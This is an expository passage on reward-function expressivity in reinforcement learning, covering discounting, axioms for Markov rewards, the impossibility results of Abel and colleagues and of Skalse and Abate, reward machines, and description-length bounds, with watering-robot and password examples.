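This utility jumps in the opposite direction from the password utility. Histories in which the agent waits a very long time and then acts score close to 1, but the similar history in which it waits forever scores 0. In the password case, the perfect history scores higher than similar histories, so a best policy exists even without continuity. Discounting removes the problem with waiting. With γ = 0.9, acting at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ⁻¹(1 − 1/t), which peaks at about 0.547 when t = 4. The owner gets an agent that acts at step 4, but that choice comes from the discount factor, not the original preference.

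A more basic problem with unbounded utilities is that expected utility may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2018) considers an agent that assigns positive probability to every computable environment, with a computable lower bound on each probability. The agent's utility depends only on its observations. If a program can find observations that guarantee utility above any given bound, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If a program can also find observations that guarantee utility below any given bound, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

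The proof builds a sequence of environments, all compatible with what the agent has seen so far, whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. It gets this growth from the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, which exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the one that limits how fast the probabilities fall. The sum that defines expected utility then contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result, including a smaller set of environments or a utility that no program can compute, and suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest. The theorem does not apply to the growing penalties for disclosing the password, because their discounted total stays between 0 and 1.

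### When single steps are enough

All the conversions so far allow a reward to depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues point out that this makes the reward hypothesis almost trivially true once preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but computing such a reward generally requires remembering the complete history. A harder question is when a utility can be written as a sum of rewards if each possible step must have the same reward whatever came before it.

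A constant discount is often too rigid for this. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. Some routes involve jumping:

| Start | Jump down as soon as possible | Stay one step first, then jump |
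|---|---|---|
| Middle path | 80 | 70 |
| High path | 70 | 60 |

These values do not look irrational, but no rewards can produce them. With γ = 0.9, a step along the middle path must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and a step along the high path must earn 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards add up to −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, so the high path is worth 10 less than the middle path when it was supposed to be worth 50 more. Changing the discount does not help, because for any γ < 1 the reward for a middle step exceeds the reward for a high step by 10 − 10γ.

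The numbers fit if each step has its own discount as well as its own reward. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5. Staying there forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying one step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. His objects of preference are pairs of a starting state and a policy, because a bare history does not reveal what the agent would have done in a dangerous place it narrowly avoided. Four of the axioms are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the other three concern time:

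- Two policies that generate the same process from a state are equally good there.
- Preferences are dynamically consistent: the agent ranks plans for the rest of the interaction the same way just before and just after taking an action.
- What the agent does after step n matters less and less as n grows, which he calls horizon continuity.

Bowling and colleagues give a familiar example of dynamic inconsistency. Someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on day 100 they take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

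The axioms imply that a policy's value is the reward for the first step plus a multiple of the expected value of the rest. The multiplier may depend on the state and action, and may exceed 1 if the agent cannot rely on repeating the step. Suppose an agent keeps trying to stay on the high path but slips to the middle path half the time, and each attempt multiplies later value by 1.2. If each attempt earns a reward of 25, and jumping to the low path after a slip is worth 80, the value X of trying satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (½X + ½ × 80), so X = 182.5.

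For any constant discount γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward under which the best policy stays best and has the right value. The order of the other policies can change, as it does for the high and middle paths in the cliff example, so the construction meets the weakest demand on a reward but not the strongest.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a similar result for preferences over histories by adding one axiom, memorylessness, to the usual four. It says that which of two futures is better from a given state doesn't depend on what the agent did before reaching that state. The utility of a history is then the reward for the first step plus a positive multiplier times the utility of the rest, so the utility function can be specified with a reward and a multiplier for each step instead of a number for each history.

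The multiplier permits some odd-looking preferences. Suppose a Friday party is worth 2 and an early night is worth 1, but the early night makes everything on Saturday count four times as much. A Saturday concert is worth 2 and a film 1. The party is better than the early night, and the concert is better than the film. Yet the party followed by the concert is worth 2 + 2 = 4, while the early night followed by the film is worth 1 + 4 × 1 = 5. A plain sum of rewards could never rank the pair of worse halves above the pair of better ones. (If the state on Saturday morning recorded how tired the person was, this objection would disappear, because the concert after a party would be a different step from the concert after a good night's sleep.)

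To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to an axiom called additivity, which forces every multiplier to equal 1. Their strictest axiom, path-obliviousness, makes all routes between the same two states equally good. The utility is then a number for the final state minus a number for the starting state. They suggest that chess and freestyle swimming fit this description but figure skating does not, because judges score the whole performance.

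### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues state the condition in a way that covers constant discounts, plain sums and everything in between. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the strength of the preference between them, but it must shrink it by a factor that depends only on the step. If t is the step, A and B are lotteries over futures, and t·A means "t happens, then A", the condition in terms of utility is

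u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

An axiom has to refer to preferences, not to utilities. Lotteries make this possible, because an even lottery between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C when A beats B by the same margin as C beats D. Unequal odds express unequal margins. Writing γ for γ(t) and ∼ for "exactly as good as", temporal γ-indifference is the requirement that

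1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A.

When γ = 1, this means that if two futures are equally likely, the agent does not care which of them a given step delays.

If B is the empty history and its utility is set to 0, the equation for utilities becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). The reward for a step is then the utility of that step on its own, so the rewards are Markov. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences produced by such rewards and discounts satisfy all five axioms.

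The exactly-once utility violates the new axiom. Let t be watering in the morning, A watering at noon and B waiting at noon. The lottery on the left-hand side scores 0 whatever γ is, because t·A contains two waterings and B contains none. The lottery on the right-hand side scores 1, because t·B and A each contain exactly one. Watering in the morning reverses the preference for watering at noon, which a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do.

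The failure also shows up when we compute the discount. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm finds the reward and discount for each step by comparing one-step and two-step histories, using γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For a watering robot with no clock, two waterings are worth 0 and one is worth 1, so the formula gives a discount of −1. Adding the "watered today" flag to the state removes the conflict by making the second watering a different step from the first.

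| Condition added to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with 0 ≤ γ(t) ≤ 1 | Bowling and colleagues |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(first state) | Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh |

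A discount that varies by step also solves the password problem without huge penalties. If a earns 0 with a discount of 1, and b earns −1 with a discount of 0, the first disclosure lowers the return by exactly 1 whenever it happens, and the zero discount cancels everything after it. Every history's return is then its utility minus 1. The robot needs no memory and no reward exceeds 1 in size, because the discount replaces the exploding penalties. Pitis's axioms rule this preference out, since switching to b after n steps matters however large n is, which violates horizon continuity.

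For endless interactions, Bowling and colleagues call one policy at least as good as another if its histories of length n are at least as good as the other's for every large enough n. Abel and Ho describe this rule as a natural choice but only one of several. The choice affects the ranking in the password example. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to disclose the password will certainly disclose it eventually, so its utility is 0, the same as that of a robot that discloses it at once. But after any finite number of steps, there is still some chance that the coin-tossing robot hasn't disclosed it, so the rule ranks that robot strictly higher.

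Preferences that fail these tests may still have a step-by-step structure. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which one can evaluate a course of events recursively, combining the present with the future one period at a time. The rule for combining them may depend on the full history. Dynamic consistency is again among the axioms. Applying such a rule requires remembering the history or finding a smaller state that contains everything relevant from it.

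### Exact values and real agents

The reference-policy conversion uses V(h), an exact expected utility. Calculating it directly requires knowing the probability of every observation and averaging over every possible continuation. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a hundred-step interaction has 4¹⁰⁰ histories, about 10⁶⁰. No real agent or owner can compute this sum except in small or very regular environments.

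Mistakes in V can cancel out over a finite interaction. Suppose the reference policy is "always wait", and the owner of the two-step robot puts V after a morning watering at 0.6 instead of 1. The robot gets 0.6 for the morning watering, then either 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for waiting in the evening or 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for watering again. The totals are still 1 and 0. Any fixed guess cancels out in the same way, provided the last value is the true utility of the finished history. For the same reason, rewards the owner worked out in one house still add up to the right totals in another house with the same steps.

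The cancellation fails if the owner revises the guess partway through the day. If the owner corrects 0.6 to 1 in the afternoon, waiting in the evening earns 1 − 1 = 0, and the day's total is 0.6. A day when the robot waters only in the evening still totals 1. The robot now has a reason to put off watering until the evening, although the owner likes both days equally.

An endless interaction has no final step at which the true utility can correct the guesses. With the reference policy "always b", for example, V is exactly right at every step, yet the rewards carry no information about the password. Estimation errors also grow with the rewards. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in V at step 100 changes that step's reward by about 340, and the next reward must contain an offsetting error for the total to be correct.

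The equivalence also assumes that the agent takes all future rewards into account. A short-sighted robot that maximises only its next expected reward will choose the action that would be best if the reference policy took over from then on. This can be sensible if the reference policy is good, and it is optimal if the reference policy is the best one. But an owner who already had the best policy could install it without using rewards. Giving the whole utility as a reward at the end requires no reference policy or estimates, and leaves the agent to work out which of its actions mattered.

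## Tasks that a Markov reward cannot express

The axioms of Bowling and colleagues determine which preferences a Markov reward can express, but they are hard to apply to a particular task. A more direct approach is to fix an environment, its states and a discount factor, write down the task, and look for a Markov reward that expresses it. Some very simple tasks have no such reward.

### Three kinds of task

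Abel and colleagues let an owner state a task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories, which are sequences of N states and actions. The rankings may have many levels and leave some pairs unranked. The policies are deterministic and choose each action based only on the current state. A reward expresses a task about policies if their expected returns from the start state meet all of the task's conditions. For a task about trajectories, the returns of the trajectories themselves must meet the conditions.

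Their main theorem is that, in some environments, each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. But in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

The standard counterexample has two states, two actions and transitions that do not depend on the action. The watering robot with a two-step day is an example. Its clock alternates between morning and evening whatever the robot does. The owner accepts the two policies under which the robot waters exactly once a day and rejects the other two.

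Let m be the discounted number of mornings, 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and let e be the discounted number of evenings, γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. With γ = 0.9, m is about 5.26 and e about 4.74. The robot cannot affect the clock, so m and e are the same for every policy. Writing r(morning, water) for the reward for watering in the morning, and so on, the four values are:

- V(water, wait) = m·r(morning, water) + e·r(evening, wait)
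- V(wait, water) = m·r(morning, wait) + e·r(evening, water)
- V(water, water) = m·r(morning, water) + e·r(evening, water)
- V(wait, wait) = m·r(morning, wait) + e·r(evening, wait)

The first two values contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(water, wait) + V(wait, water) = V(water, water) + V(wait, wait).

No Markov reward can give both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right. If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest value, the unacceptable ones must average that same value. Neither can exceed it, so all four tie.

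A Markov reward could not express this task in any other environment with the same two states and two actions either. From any policy that is not the best, one can reach a best policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. If every acceptable policy has higher value than every unacceptable one, then a path like this that starts at an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable ones. But "water, wait" and "wait, water" differ in both states, so every path between them passes through an unacceptable policy. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid whose task is to keep moving in any one direction, because turning in just one square breaks the rule.

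### One policy is easy, a set is harder

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. In each state, the reward is 0 for the action the policy chooses and −1 for every other action. The policy then has a return of 0, and no policy can do better.

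This is compatible with the impossibility result because a reward is assigned to each action in each state separately. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some reward if and only if it consists of exactly the policies that keep to a list of permitted actions in each state. If such a set contains both "water, wait" and "wait, water", the morning and evening lists must each include both actions, so the set also contains "water, water" and "wait, wait".

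Few sets have this form except in very small problems. With two states and two actions, 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies qualify. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets, of which 7⁴ = 2,401 qualify.

These counts assume that the robot can reach every state. Policies that differ only in a state it never reaches, such as a dry morning in a place where it rains every morning, have equal value, so a reward can make them all optimal but none uniquely optimal. A Markov reward also cannot make a randomised policy uniquely optimal. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

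Some sets of acceptable policies become expressible if the policies in them need not have equal value. If the owner wants the plant watered at least once a day, the only unacceptable policy is "wait, wait". No list of permitted actions excludes only that policy, so no reward makes exactly the other three optimal. But a reward of 1 for each watering gives those three values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and gives "wait, wait" a value of 0. Every acceptable policy then has a higher value than the unacceptable one, which meets the looser requirement that Abel and colleagues also study.

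### Finding a reward, or showing there is none

An owner does not need to guess whether a reward exists. Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either constructs one or reports that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable policy and each policy on this list, calculate the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state.
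3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Each policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknowns, with the numbers from step 2 as weights.
4. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and require that value to exceed the value of each policy on the list by at least ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no reward does.

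Step 5 is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. Checking the neighbouring policies is enough because any other unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. This sequence of changes must pass through a neighbour before it enters the acceptable set, so the original policy's value is no higher than that neighbour's. With four states and three actions, each policy has only eight neighbours.

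For the exactly-once task, both unacceptable policies are neighbours. If V is the value shared by the acceptable policies, step 4 requires V ≥ V(water, water) + ε and V ≥ V(wait, wait) + ε. The two unacceptable values sum to 2V, so adding the inequalities gives 2V ≥ 2V + 2ε. Therefore ε cannot be positive, and the procedure outputs that no reward exists.

The procedure runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. That size includes the description of the task, which may have to list every policy if the task is a full ranking. The guarantee also requires that rewards can take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function expresses a given ranking is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

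The same method can search for one reward that works in several environments, by combining their requirements. Such a reward may not exist even when each environment has one of its own. Suppose the task is to choose action a in room 1 and action b in room 2. In one house, a keeps the robot in its room and b moves it to the other, so the robot ends up in room 1. In another house the effects are reversed, and it ends up in room 2. A reward that depends only on the room must favour room 1 in the first house and room 2 in the second. (A reward that also depends on the action handles both houses easily, by paying for a in room 1 and b in room 2.)

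### Experiments with random tasks

Abel and colleagues used the procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random but fixed transitions and γ = 0.95. A set usually contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

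In nearly every setting, there were some sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward could express. More sets were expressible under the looser requirement, and fewer were when the acceptable policies differed more. Skalse and Abate's lists of permitted actions explain why larger differences had this effect. With 81 policies there are 3,240 possible pairs. If the robot can reach every state, only the 324 pairs that differ in a single state, or one in ten, can be described by such a list. But real owners do not choose acceptable policies at random, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a Markov reward cannot express their tasks.

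A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the procedure constructs. The agent moved around a 4 × 3 grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.65 and slipped to each side with probability 0.175. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire moved at right angles to it and relied on slips to make progress.

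The researchers compared the constructed reward with the usual one of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They trained the agent with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated this 50 times. With the constructed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward, its final policy was on average close to an acceptable one but didn't match it exactly. The usual reward favours somewhat different behaviour, so this mismatch isn't a failure. The constructed reward also had an advantage because the procedure built it from the acceptable policies.

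### Several goals, caution and possibility

Skalse and Abate mostly use the strongest standard, which requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, for the same reason as Subramani and colleagues. They find that almost no task in three broad classes has a Markov reward that meets this standard.

Multi-objective tasks are those with several rewards and a rule for combining them. Suppose one reward measures the health of the plant and another the cleanliness of the floor. Each policy then has two expected returns, and the owner might rank policies by any of these rules:

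- Compare the plant returns first, and use the floor returns only to break ties.
- Compare the lower of the two returns.
- Count how many of the returns reach a set threshold.
- Maximise the floor return, provided the plant return reaches a threshold.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. None of the four rules is equivalent to a weighted sum, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. The tie-breaking rule, for instance, allows no loss to the plant for the sake of a cleaner floor, whereas a weighted sum allows a small enough loss, however large the plant's weight. The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining several people's utilities.

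Risk-averse tasks are different because a utility over histories can often express them. For example, someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility, which grows more slowly as the return rises. To express it with a Markov reward, we would need a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old return. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least ½, no Markov reward can do this for every possible sequence of steps.

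The reason is fairly simple. Let G₁ be the old return, and suppose the return G₂ of another Markov reward ranks all sequences of steps in the same order. Let x be the step with the lowest old reward and y the step with the highest. In a sequence that contains only x and y, let α be the sum of the discount factors at the y steps. Then

G₁ = r₁(x)·[1/(1 − γ) − α] + r₁(y)·α
G₂ = r₂(x)·[1/(1 − γ) − α] + r₂(y)·α.

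For these sequences, G₁ and G₂ are both straight-line functions of α, so G₂ is a straight-line function of G₁. When γ is at least ½, α can take any value from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), depending on which steps are y. (For γ = ½, choosing the steps is equivalent to writing α in binary.) These sequences therefore cover every value that G₁ can have. Any other sequence ties with one of them under G₁, and must also tie with it under G₂. G₂ is therefore a straight-line function of G₁ for all sequences, so it cannot be strictly concave.

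A particular environment may rule out most of these sequences. If its states form a tree, so that only one route leads to each state, then each state records everything that has happened, and the new return can be any function of the old one. Skalse and Abate reply that building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not carry over to a different environment.

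Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state, which it can follow without ever going back. In any one environment, a Markov reward can express this instruction by penalising entry to every state from which return is impossible. In another environment the same state may have a way back, so no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment. A utility over histories has the same problem, because a history doesn't record what else the agent could have done.

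This limitation matters less when the owner knows the environment well. For a robot in one familiar house, a list of dead ends may be enough. Skalse and Abate are concerned with agents that learn in unknown environments, or that train in a simulator and then work in the real world. An instruction to avoid states from which danger is close may be more robust to errors in the simulator than an instruction to avoid danger itself. They also sketch, but do not implement, a way to train such an agent. It would learn a separate estimate of how easily it can return to the start from each state, and its main reward would depend on that estimate.

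### Seventeen formats compared

An owner who finds Markov rewards too limited might look for a practical format that can express everything. Subramani and colleagues searched for one among 17 formats. They say that format X can express format Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can. They determined whether the first format can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, counting each format paired with itself.

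Functions from policies to numbers are among the most expressive formats, since they include every format that gives each policy a numerical score. Only formats that rank policies without numbers can express more, for example by using tie-breaking rules. Functions from trajectories to numbers are less expressive, but still more expressive than Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic.

One of the 17 formats looks much weaker than functions from trajectories but can express exactly as much. It calculates an ordinary discounted return for each trajectory, applies a function f to that return, and averages the results. For example, if the nine kinds of step have rewards 0 to 8 and γ = 0.1, a trajectory with rewards 3, 1, 4, … has the return 3.14…. The digits record every step, so f can assign any score to each trajectory. This equivalence is of little practical use, because the fiftieth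 step affects only the fiftieth digit.

Five more practical formats each produce rankings that none of the other four can. Two of them, reward machines and linear temporal logic, evaluate the course of events. Formulas in linear temporal logic combine statements about single steps with words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", as in "no market until gold". A formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true of the trajectory it produces.

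| Format | Score of a policy | One limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards from a machine with memory | Small changes to the policy change the score only slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | Without chance, it cannot put three policies in strict order |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | It ignores any finite opening stretch |
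| Regularised reward | Expected return with a term for the policy's action probabilities | It cannot rank both exactly-once policies above the other two |
| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the expected return | Policies with equal expected returns tie |

In the password task, the formula "always keep the password secret" gives a score of 1 to a robot that never leaks the password and 0 to a robot with any fixed chance of leaking it at each step, however small. A reward machine with a constant discount cannot reproduce this ranking, because its rewards are bounded.

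Subramani and colleagues conclude that no format is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They proved the comparisons of expressiveness but only suspect that the most expressive formats are intractable in general, and they leave the trade-off to later research. Their results give an owner a reason to decide on the task before choosing a format.

### Adding memory

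Many of these failures disappear if the state contains the right information about the past. The most general method is to make the entire history the state, which turns any history-based reward into a Markov reward but greatly increases the number of states. A reward machine instead keeps a summary of the history.

A robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a market at the left end and gold at the right end. It should fetch gold once and then go to the market, where the task ends. Suppose the state is only the robot's square, γ = 0.9, going straight from the start to the market is worth M, and a trip from the start to the gold and back is worth g. Fetching gold once before going to the market is worth g + 0.81M, because the trip delays the market by two steps. If g is greater than 0.19M, the robot fetches gold, but when it returns to the start it faces the same choice, so it fetches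 gold again and never reaches the market. If g is less than 0.19M, it goes to the market without gold. If they are equal, all these plans tie. So no choice of rewards makes one trip for gold followed by the market strictly best.

A reward machine with the conditions "no gold", "carrying gold" and "finished" solves this. It starts in "no gold" and moves to "carrying gold" when the robot reaches the gold. It gives a reward of 1 only when the robot enters the market while the machine is in "carrying gold".

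| Step | Square | Machine's condition after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | No gold | – |
| 1 | Gold | Carrying gold | 0 |
| 2 | Start | Carrying gold | 0 |
| 3 | Market | Finished | 1 |

The state now consists of the square and the machine's condition. From the start square without gold, the robot gets the best return, 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, by going right. From the same square with gold, it gets the best return, 1, by going left. A policy that depended only on the square could not go right without gold and left with it, so the memory helps in choosing actions as well as in defining the reward.

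*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* uses a larger version of this task. The agent must find equipment, mine gold or platinum and then reach the market, while avoiding traps. A machine with five conditions gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The machine also speeds up learning. When the agent enters the market empty-handed, the algorithm can compute the reward the machine would have given in each of its other conditions, and update its estimates for those as well.

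The agent can learn the machine from experience, but ordinary methods fail when rewards are noisy. If the price of gold fluctuates, for example, they find either no machine that fits or a very large one that fits the noise. In the paper (short version 2022), the machine draws each reward at random from a range. The learning algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in the limit if the agent knows how large the noise can be and the noise does not hide the difference between two average rewards. Someone must usually also supply the labels that the machine reads, such as "gold found".

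A finite machine cannot count without limit. If the robot must deliver exactly as many bars as it has mined, a machine that handles up to ten bars needs a separate condition for each number of undelivered bars, so no finite machine can handle every number. Abel and Ho list an alternative that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2025, which represents goals as programs that produce rewards. Such a program can keep a counter. Abel and Ho also cite Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), who add a running total to what the agent observes so that it can pursue goals such as keeping a return within a given range. A running total also removes the obstacle to caution in a finite interaction, because the reward for a step can then depend on how much the agent has already earned.

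Memory does not help with the rule that compares the lower of two expected returns. Whether one plant's expected return is too low depends on what would have happened on other days, which a record of a single day does not contain. To follow the instruction to remain able to go back, the agent needs information about the environment, which it must learn or the owner must supply.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

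Abel and Ho, who take the meaning of a reward to be the preferences it produces, borrow their distinction from linguistics. An active and a passive sentence can differ in form, or syntax, while describing the same event. A Markov reward, a reward machine and a formula can likewise be different forms of one goal. The impossibility results then say that some meanings have no expression in a given language. (Abel and Ho's informal version says that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, which the single-state environment contradicts.)

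Some additions to a reward function leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a daily bonus for beating the previous day's time. The runner can collect bonuses indefinitely by running slowly one day and faster the next. A matching penalty for getting slower removes this incentive, because the bonuses and penalties cancel whenever the runner's time returns to an earlier value. With discounting, the bonus must be γφ(s′) − φ(s) to preserve the optimal behaviour, where γ is the discount factor, φ gives each state a number, s is the old state and s′ is the new one.

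Two forms with the same meaning can still differ in usefulness. Eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but starting to plan one meal is easier than listing all the restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards have a practical advantage because they allow dynamic programming, in which an agent calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Abel and Ho suggest that computational complexity and description length may also matter if one starts from preferences and then looks for a form. They note that research on goals has so far paid little attention to either.

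## How large each representation must be

A format that can express a task may still need more numbers than anyone could write down. We can count them for a version of the watering robot that has a moisture sensor instead of a clock. At each step the robot waters or waits, then reads "wet" or "dry". The sensor is unreliable, so either reading can follow either action.

### Counting the entries

Each step can go 2 × 2 = 4 ways, so three steps give 4³ = 64 complete histories. A deterministic behaviour consists of one action before any reading, one for each of the two possible first readings, and one for each of the four possible pairs of readings. These seven decisions give 2⁷ = 128 behaviours, so seven bits are enough to specify one. The robot with the clock also had 128 policies, but only by coincidence, because its seven decisions depended on its own earlier actions. *Decision-Theoretic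 Planning* (2011) gives the general form of the sum, in which each extra step multiplies the number of new decisions by the number of possible observations.

A utility over histories needs 64 numbers here, and a utility over policies needs 128, one for each behaviour. If the utility over policies also distinguishes them by what they would do after actions they never take, each policy consists of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decisions, so the utility needs 2²¹ numbers, about two million. A history-based reward needs a number for each possible history at every step, or 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 in total. A reward that depends only on the latest action and reading needs four.

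The table repeats the count for ten steps and for a text of 1,000 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The count for the text is based on a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with a user writing the first half of the text and the model writing the second half.

| What one must write down | 3 steps | 10 steps | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 7 bits | 1,023 bits | about 8 × 10²⁵⁰³ bits |
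| Utility over histories | 64 numbers | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 numbers | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ numbers |
| Utility over policies | 128 numbers | 2¹⁰²³ ≈ 9 × 10³⁰⁷ numbers | 10 to the power 2.5 × 10²⁵⁰³ |
| History-based reward | 84 numbers | 1,398,100 numbers | just over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ numbers |
| Reward on the latest step | 4 numbers | 4 numbers | 100,000 numbers |

Only a reward function whose input is just the latest step stays manageable in size. For text, such a function can do little more than score some words higher than others.

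Nobody stores behaviour in a table of this kind either. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters occupies 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, yet it can answer any of the 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts because it is a program that computes its answers.

### Programs instead of tables

A program can replace a table whenever the entries follow a pattern. For the exactly-once utility, the program only has to count the waterings in a history, and the same code works for histories of three steps or a thousand. The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it.

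A function's description length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that one can invent a language in which a single character stands for any chosen function. Switching languages changes all description lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Comparisons of length are therefore meaningful only in an ordinary language, and only when the difference is large.

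Most utility functions have no short program in any language. Suppose a utility over the 64 histories may use only the scores 0 and 1. There are 2⁶⁴ such utilities. The number of programs shorter than 44 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁴³ = 2⁴⁴ − 1,

and each program computes at most one utility. So fewer than one utility in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has a program shorter than 44 bits. In general, if there are N histories, a plain list of the scores takes N bits, and fewer than one utility in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than that list.

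For ten steps, fewer than 1 in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ zero-one utilities can be computed by a program under a million bits. For the 1,000-token text, a typical zero-one utility needs a program of about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ bits. If scores can be any real number, most utilities have no program, because there are far more real numbers than programs.

The utilities an owner can write, store or learn are therefore a tiny subset of those the format allows. Even a limit of a billion bits excludes nearly every utility over long histories, and critics who call such utilities empty have in mind the format without a limit. The same count applies to behaviours. Of the 2¹⁰²³ ten-step behaviours, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the plain list of 1,023 decisions.

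### From a policy to a utility, and from a utility to a policy

A utility can make a chosen policy π best, as a Markov reward can, by running the program for π at each step of a history and returning 1 if every action matches and 0 otherwise. The utility's program is the program for π plus a loop that makes the comparisons. Writing K for description length,

K(U) ≤ K(π) + c₁,

where c₁ is the length of the loop and is the same for every policy. Call this the copying bound. For a ten-step behaviour with no pattern, the utility takes roughly 1,023 bits plus the loop, although its table has over a million entries. For the three-step robot the bound is not much use, since the loop is much longer than the seven bits it copies.

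In the other direction, a planner can compute a best policy from a utility U and an environment e. It uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last action and keeping the best action after each possible history, with a fixed rule for ties. The whole procedure takes a few lines of code, so the resulting policy π* satisfies

K(π*) ≤ K(U) + K(e) + K(planner) + c₂,

where c₂ covers the code that joins the three programs. Call this the planning bound.

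A utility can be shorter than its best policy by at most about the combined length of the environment and the planner. Suppose the shortest program for a policy has 10,000 bits, the environment's has 6,000 and the planner's has 500. Any utility from which the planner derives that policy must have at least about 3,500 bits, and a utility of about 10,000 bits that yields the policy always exists.

Perfect chess is simple when measured by description length, which counts bits and ignores running time. The rules, a score for winning and a planner that works backwards from the end all fit on a few pages, so by the planning bound perfect play also has a short program, but no computer could finish running it. A compact objective leaves the rest of the specification to a model of the environment and to search or training, which still require computation. The copying utility doesn't reduce computation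 either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate score has to run π once for every available action, and then chooses the same action as π.

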